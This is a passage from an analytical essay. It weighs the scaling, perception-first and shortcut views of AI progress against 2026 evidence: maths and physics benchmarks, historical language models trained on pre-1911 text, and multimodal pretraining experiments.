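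Models have made similar progress on physics calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave Astra 50 unpublished problems from theoretical research, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. Astra got the right final answer to 49, for less than $3 each on average. The graders had first marked several of these answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

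These results support the scaling view, provided reinforcement learning is included among the modest additions. They are weaker evidence against Sutton, who treats mathematics as a special case, and LeCun, who expected models to do well with symbols. They count most against the idea that a system trained on human writing can't exceed human ability.

### The creative leap

According to IT之家, Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy thinks language models can't replace human genius because they can't make creative leaps. He wants AI systems to run simulations in which they have a virtual body, so they develop physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code.

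Einstein described this kind of leap in a letter of 1952. A scientist starts from experience, arrives at basic principles, and deduces consequences that others can check. The deduction is logical, but no chain of logic leads from experience to the principles, which Einstein thought people reach by intuition. An example from his own work might be the thought that someone falling freely from a roof would not feel their own weight, which became a starting point for general relativity. A system could be very good at deduction and still never have that thought.

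The Riemann hypothesis is a weak counterexample because Riemann had already stated the goal. So are the physics problems, which Chandra and colleagues chose because they were well defined. But proofs can require new concepts, and most people would call an idea that connects two distant parts of mathematics a leap. If a system can make leaps inside a proof, Zahavy's objection has to be about choosing questions and principles.

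The proposed remedy is harder to defend than the objection. Many major advances in mathematics owe little to the sense of falling or pushing, and having a body was not enough for people to discover relativity. A language model can also write a simulation and experiment with it, as the systems that play Chollet's games already do on a small scale. Physical intuition may help with some discoveries without being the source of invention in general. ARC Prize assumes that the next gap is in coming up with new ideas, and is preparing a fourth test for early 2027 that will require them. Training a system only on what people knew in 1911, as Hassabis proposes, would test Zahavy's claim more directly.

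### Judgment without an answer key

Researchers have to decide which ideas are worth testing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human judges.

Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 95 per cent of cases, so even the best model barely beat chance. In November, Sarah Wang tested three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is too small to establish that models are getting worse, but the results show no sign of the improvement that the same models show in mathematics. The experts could be wrong about which proposals are good. In physics, someone could redo the calculation and find that the model was right,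 but finding out which of two research proposals was better might take years and a lot of money.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They do not claim that progress has stopped. Marcus similarly predicted in September that Astra would do best where answers can be checked and have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. An obvious explanation is that reinforcement learning needs checkable answers.

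虎嗅网 reports that an AI system running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests without scrutiny, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so one failure proves little. But the leave approvals show a kind of mistake that a computer could not have caught by checking each one. The problem appeared only when too few people turned up for work.

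Reliability matters more in such jobs because errors build up unnoticed, and a shopkeeper can't redo a bad month the way a mathematician can discard a failed proof and ask for another. The same article reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours on tasks that it completes half of the time, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

### Whether Tenenbaum's failures still occur

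Tenenbaum's list of surprising failures needs updating. Tenenbaum notes that OpenAI's o1 could not play tic-tac-toe in December 2024, when it already performed on a par with some of the best high school students at contest mathematics. A model that can work out an unexplained game in fewer moves than most people is unlikely to fail at tic-tac-toe now.

It is harder to say whether the latest models would still do poorly on the contest for third and fourth graders. Their success at research mathematics doesn't settle the question, because GPT-5.2 did poorly on the contest despite its perfect AIME score. Contest problems for young children often depend on pictures, such as counting the cubes in a stack or finding the shape that completes a pattern. If GPT-5.2 failed because it misread the drawings, better vision might be enough to fix this. If it failed on problems given entirely in words, that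 would be better evidence of the fragile reasoning Tenenbaum has in mind. The overall score is a year old and doesn't show which kind of problem GPT-5.2 got wrong.

For a few months, the ARC-AGI-3 games supported Tenenbaum's prediction that new gaps would keep appearing. People could play the games at once, but in the spring GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September that gap had nearly closed. Critics can still find tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, but the next generation of models may be able to do them.

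## Tests that would tell the positions apart

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how, in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and settle a series of combinatorial conjectures. A 16-year-old with a laptop produced some of these results. Every side in the dispute can claim them as support. Supporters of scaling can say that the systems began by predicting text. Sutton can credit the later reinforcement learning, and Tenenbaum can credit the programs that check the proofs. Those who hold the shortcut view can credit the centuries of mathematics in the training text. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

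Finding out which ingredient matters means changing one of them and keeping the others fixed, which comparisons between commercial systems almost never do.

### How much a result should count

A result favours one position over another only if it was more likely under that position than under the other. Suppose someone considers the scaling view and the perception-first view equally likely, and researchers then test whether a system trained mainly on text can learn to control an unfamiliar robot as quickly as one trained on video.

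| | Scaling view | Perception-first view |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success if the view is right | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that the view is right and the test succeeds | 20% | 5% |
| Probability after a success | 80% | 20% |

The last row comes from dividing 20 and 5 by their total, 25. Only the ratio between the two chances matters, so 80 and 20 per cent would have given the same answer. If success had been 90 per cent likely under both views, the third row would read 45 and 45, and the odds would still be even. For much the same reason, high scores in mathematics exams are little evidence against LeCun, who expected them too.

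A failure would be weaker evidence than a success. The probability of failure is 60 per cent if the scaling view is right and 90 per cent if the perception-first view is right, so a failure would lower the probability of the scaling view only from 50 to 40 per cent.

### What each position predicts

| Test | Scaling view | Perception-first view | Shortcut view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train matched networks with and without language, then give them nonverbal tasks | Language helps, but enough of any rich data might do as well | Language makes little difference to basic reasoning | Language helps a lot with analogies and other people's beliefs, but little with physical skill |
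| Train only on text from before 1911 and look for general relativity | A large enough model derives it, with reinforcement learning | The model fails without simulation or experiment | The model recovers ideas already common in 1911 but seldom gets further |
| Train on video and action without text | Abstract reasoning may appear, but at a much higher cost | Abstract reasoning appears, and language then comes quickly | Animal-like skills appear, and abstract reasoning is slow to follow |
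| Add images to text at equal compute | Reasoning in text gains nothing that more text would not provide | Reasoning improves broadly, and more so with scale | Reasoning improves only on matters people seldom write down |

Some of these predictions come from people who hold the views, and the others are inferences from what they have said. The perception-first column groups together people who disagree. Tenenbaum, for instance, doubts that sensory data alone would produce a world model, so he wouldn't expect adding images to help much.

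### Training with and without language

Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing the two kinds of network on nonverbal versions of the same tasks. In a test of analogy, a network might see two identical cups and then choose either two identical shoes or a shoe and a hat. The two shoes are the right answer because they match, as the cups do.

Lupyan and colleagues expect a system without language to struggle with such problems, but some chimpanzees can solve them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites chimpanzees with no language training that matched Sarah, a language-trained chimpanzee, at judging relations between relations. They had practised with tokens, objects that can stand for something else, and the tokens may have partly served as words. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (2026) argues against Lupyan and colleagues that nonverbal reasoning is the more basic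 ability, since children reason about space, number and causes long before they can talk.

Researchers at Meta and Oxford ran something close to the proposed comparison for *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). They trained small models from scratch on 50 billion tokens of visual data and between zero and 200 billion tokens of ordinary text. The more text they added, the better the models did on every group of visual tests. This is unsurprising for tests that ask questions in words, but text also helped models that were learning to generate images without any caption or instruction. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) likewise found that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved image generation.

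This is good evidence that text contains something useful for vision, but the model with the most text trained on five times as many tokens in total as the model with none, and so used roughly five times the compute. Other structured data, such as music or records of chess games, might have helped as much. A fairer test would give the model without text 200 billion tokens of nonverbal data. It would also test analogies and beliefs, because drawing better pictures is not the ability in dispute.

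A smaller experiment used Chollet's static puzzles. In *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning*, Ye, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a network to solve the puzzles as pictures while also using human-written descriptions of them. The descriptions improved its results. But a good description reveals much of the rule that the solver has to find, so the network received hints as well as language. Training another copy with diagrams of the rules instead would separate the effect of language from the effect of the hints.

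Language would be hard to keep out of even a well-designed experiment. Films contain signs, speech and subtitles, and people decide where to point the camera. A network trained on films could pick up some of the culture the test is supposed to exclude.

### Physics from before 1911

A major advantage of Hassabis's 1911 test over ordinary benchmarks is that the system can't have read the answer, because Einstein did not finish general relativity until 1915. Mentat's *The Einstein test* (2026) describes another version, in which the training text stops before 1905 and the system has to arrive at special relativity. In May 2026, Hassabis said that current systems "clearly can't" pass it.

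Researchers can't run the test by telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, particularly when it is only indirectly connected to the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try an approach that needs fewer resources, restating famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and having modern models solve them. A model may still recognise the discovery, so a success is hard to interpret.

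Several groups have therefore trained new models on old text. The table compares two of these models with two modern ones on easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. The figures come from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43 |
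| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 56 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77 |

Luo and Shinnick's own model, TypewriterLM, has nearly the same training cutoff that Hassabis proposed. But it does worse than GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, so it shouldn't be expected to rediscover later physics.

A shortage of text is part of the reason. TypewriterLM was trained on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens, of which only 70 million came from Royal Society papers. The collection is also in English, while Einstein and many of the physicists whose work he used published in German.

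In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) used more text, 260 billion tokens from before 1931, but training talkie took only about 2 × 10^22 operations, a thirtieth of what Chinchilla needed. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. At Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, a trillion tokens would suit a model of 50 billion parameters, which would take half as many operations to train as Chinchilla. The historical record may be too small for a fair test of the scaling view, which concerns what happens with very large amounts of text and compute.

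Digital copies of old text also contain transcription errors. When Levine and colleagues trained models on pages that ordinary scanning software had transcribed, the models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

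Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a historical model's training text, because library stamps, new introductions and wrong dates all bring it in. An early version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Still, the cutoffs have a measurable effect. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues found that historical models assigned lower probability to events after their cutoffs than to earlier ones, while a modern model showed no such drop.

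Reinforcement learning is another way for modern influence to leak into a model. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an early version wrote in lists after this training, as modern chatbots do. For TypewriterLM, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues accepted only answers made of words from the historical passage, plus common words such as "the". This makes leakage much less likely, but it trains a model to answer in the style of old books and does little to teach it to reason. A test of "text with additions" would need years' worth of practice problems that give no hint of later physics, and nobody has shown how to produce them.

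Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt so far by training a model on text from before 1900. He described to it experiments that physicists of the time could already have observed, according to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, which summarised a *Nature* report in September 2026. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it could not develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without explaining the phenomena.

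Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. Someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space feels pressed to the floor, just as if the lift were standing on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, regards this as the leap that language models cannot make, but thinks a modern model could plausibly deduce the rest of general relativity from it. Hla supplied most of that leap, and the model still made no progress. It was evidently too weak even for the deduction, so its failure is little evidence that language models cannot make the leap.

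If a model this small failed to derive general relativity, that would be almost no evidence against the scaling view. Suppose the two views start out equally likely, and the model's chance of success is 1 per cent on the scaling view and 0.1 per cent on the perception-first view. A failure would lower the probability of the scaling view from 50 to 49.8 per cent.

Zahavy argues that training a system to reduce its prediction errors would not have led it to replace Newton's theory of gravity. In 1911, the theory was extremely accurate, and its only known failure was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. The system would have had almost no error left to reduce.

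A supporter of scaling could answer that good compression also favors simpler explanations. In Newton's theory, it is a coincidence that the mass that makes an object hard to push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. General relativity turns this coincidence into a principle. But removing one coincidence would barely shorten a description of all human writing, so pretraining would push a model only very weakly toward finding the principle. Zahavy's argument is strong against pretraining alone but weaker against a system trained to look for inconsistencies between theories. The inconsistency between Newton's gravity and special relativity could already be found in 1911.

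Examiners could get more information by giving hints in stages and recording how many each model needed. They might begin with the clash between the theories, then add Mercury's orbit, the lift, and finally the mathematics of curved space. Larger models should need fewer hints if the scaling view is right. On Zahavy's view, nearly all models should get stuck until someone mentions the lift.

Levine and colleagues have tried something similar with computer programming. They showed models with no knowledge of digital computers a few Python programs and set them new problems. With 100 attempts at each, the models solved a few, all of them one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on web text did far better,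 as expected, since the web contains a lot of code. The historical models improved slowly but steadily with scale, which is mildly encouraging for the scaling view. It would be useful to test whether that improvement continues, and much easier than testing for genius.

### Video and action without text

If perception and action are the right foundation, a system trained on them without any text should eventually reason about abstract problems. Supporters of scaling can accept this too, so success alone would do little to distinguish the positions. The amount of data and compute the system needs would be more informative. On the shortcut view, it has to rediscover abstractions it could have learned from text, so it should need far more of both to reach the same level.

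Chollet's static puzzles are a convenient test because a system can answer them in pictures. *From Generation to Generalization* (2025) presents each puzzle as a short video that jumps from the question to the answer. The video-generating model CogVideoX1.5 solved some of them after a little extra training, although its original training included nothing like them. It remained far behind the best systems. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025) compared a video model with a language model and found that each solved some puzzles the other could not. So video teaches something about abstract patterns that a language model can miss.

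These systems also learned from text, though. CogVideoX1.5 makes videos from written descriptions, so its training included captions. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats the puzzles as images and uses no language model. But networks of that kind, like the small ones Vakde and Faisal describe, train on the puzzles themselves, so their results can't show that watching and acting in the world would lead to abstract reasoning.

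V-JEPA 2, the system from LeCun's former team at Meta, is closer to what the test requires. It was trained on a million hours of video, about as many hours as 60 four-year-olds have been awake in total, and it learned to predict and plan simple movements. LeCun could fairly reply that it learned mostly from watching and hardly at all from acting, and that it was small compared with the leading language models. Nobody has yet spent as much on such a system as companies spend on language models.

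A second stage would separate the positions better. Tenenbaum thinks children learn language quickly partly because they already have world models. If so, a system first trained on video and action should learn to talk from about 100 million words, the amount used in the BabyLM Challenge, and should be able to reason with those words. If it needed hundreds of billions of words instead, that would be evidence against the perception-first view.

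### Adding images to text

The cheapest of the four tests is to train two models with the same compute, one on text alone and the other on text and images, and compare their reasoning on problems given in words.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text, plus up to 75 billion tokens from images and the text around them. Adding images hardly changed average scores on 16 text benchmarks, but the models trained with images did better at spatial reasoning problems written entirely in words. The shortcut view predicts this improvement, because people seldom describe spatial relations in full.

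Adding images increased the compute a model needed to reach the same loss on text. With one image-related token for every ten text tokens, the model needed about 5 per cent less training on text, but the image-related tokens increased the total amount of training by 10 per cent. Reaching the same loss therefore took 4.7 per cent more compute overall, and 16.9 per cent more at the highest proportion of images.

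Other experiments produced broadly similar results. *Beyond Language Modeling* found that visual data did not harm language modelling, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found a slight drop in language scores. The second experiment used up to four times as much visual material as text, which may explain the difference, but its researchers attribute the drop mostly to the captions, which differ from ordinary prose.

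Captions could also explain Wu and colleagues' spatial result. A model that reads millions of sentences such as "a cup to the left of a plate" may improve at spatial problems without learning anything from the pictures. *More Than Seeing* (2026) controls for this by comparing models trained on identical text, some with the real images and others with blank padding in their place. Average scores on general language tests were similar. The real images helped models predict the accompanying text, and this benefit grew with compute, but the images barely affected the prediction of ordinary text. Repeating the written spatial problems with this control would show whether the images or the captions produced Wu and colleagues' gain.

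An experiment with Chollet's puzzles found a larger effect. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) describes a system in which one model infers the rule from a picture of the puzzle and another applies it in text. The system solved 13.25 per cent of the puzzles, against 9.75 per cent for a text model trained on the same 200,000 examples. But it used two models of 8 billion parameters, while the text-only approach used one. Dividing the work into two steps might have helped even without pictures.

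So far, adding images has not produced the broad improvement in reasoning that a simple version of the perception-first view predicts. LeCun can reply that these models do not learn by predicting summaries of what happens next, and Sutton can reply that looking at pictures has no consequences for them to learn from. The results count mainly against the idea that a language model lacks only visual input. They also come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and a benefit that grows with compute could matter more at a larger scale.

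### Predictions that failed or changed

Critics of language models have made several clear predictions that turned out wrong. Brooks has admitted that he was wrong about convincing conversation. In January 2022, LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a vastly more powerful GPT would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. Lupyan and colleagues note that as recently as 2023, researchers could deny that language models really learn language. They add that the models have learned causal relations that many people had thought impossible to learn by passive observation.

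Dina reports that in July 2026 LeCun still thought language models would not lead to real intelligence. This broader prediction has no date and no agreed test, so it is hard to see what could refute it before someone builds a system that he accepts as intelligent. His claim about the table was much more useful because it could be shown to be false.

Supporters of scaling have had to change their claims too. Chinchilla showed that the 2020 advice to put most new compute into larger models was wrong. More seriously, the gains of 2024 and 2025 came largely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. People who had expected larger text predictors to be enough now mostly defend text prediction combined with other methods, which is a reasonable response to the evidence but also a retreat to a claim that is easier to defend.

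Most forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they used to. Hassabis said "around 2030, plus or minus a year" in May 2026, according to Mentat, and two to three years away in October. Cotra and Chollet have also moved their dates earlier. These changes show that many well-informed people underestimated the pace of progress, but not which ingredient they underestimated.

The shortcut view has the fewest failed predictions, partly because it makes fewer risky ones. Karpathy set it out in 2025, when models were already known to be good at essays and bad at housework, so explaining that pattern is weak evidence for the view. Its prediction about images and spatial reasoning is a better test. Karpathy also said in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and that forecast could still prove wrong.
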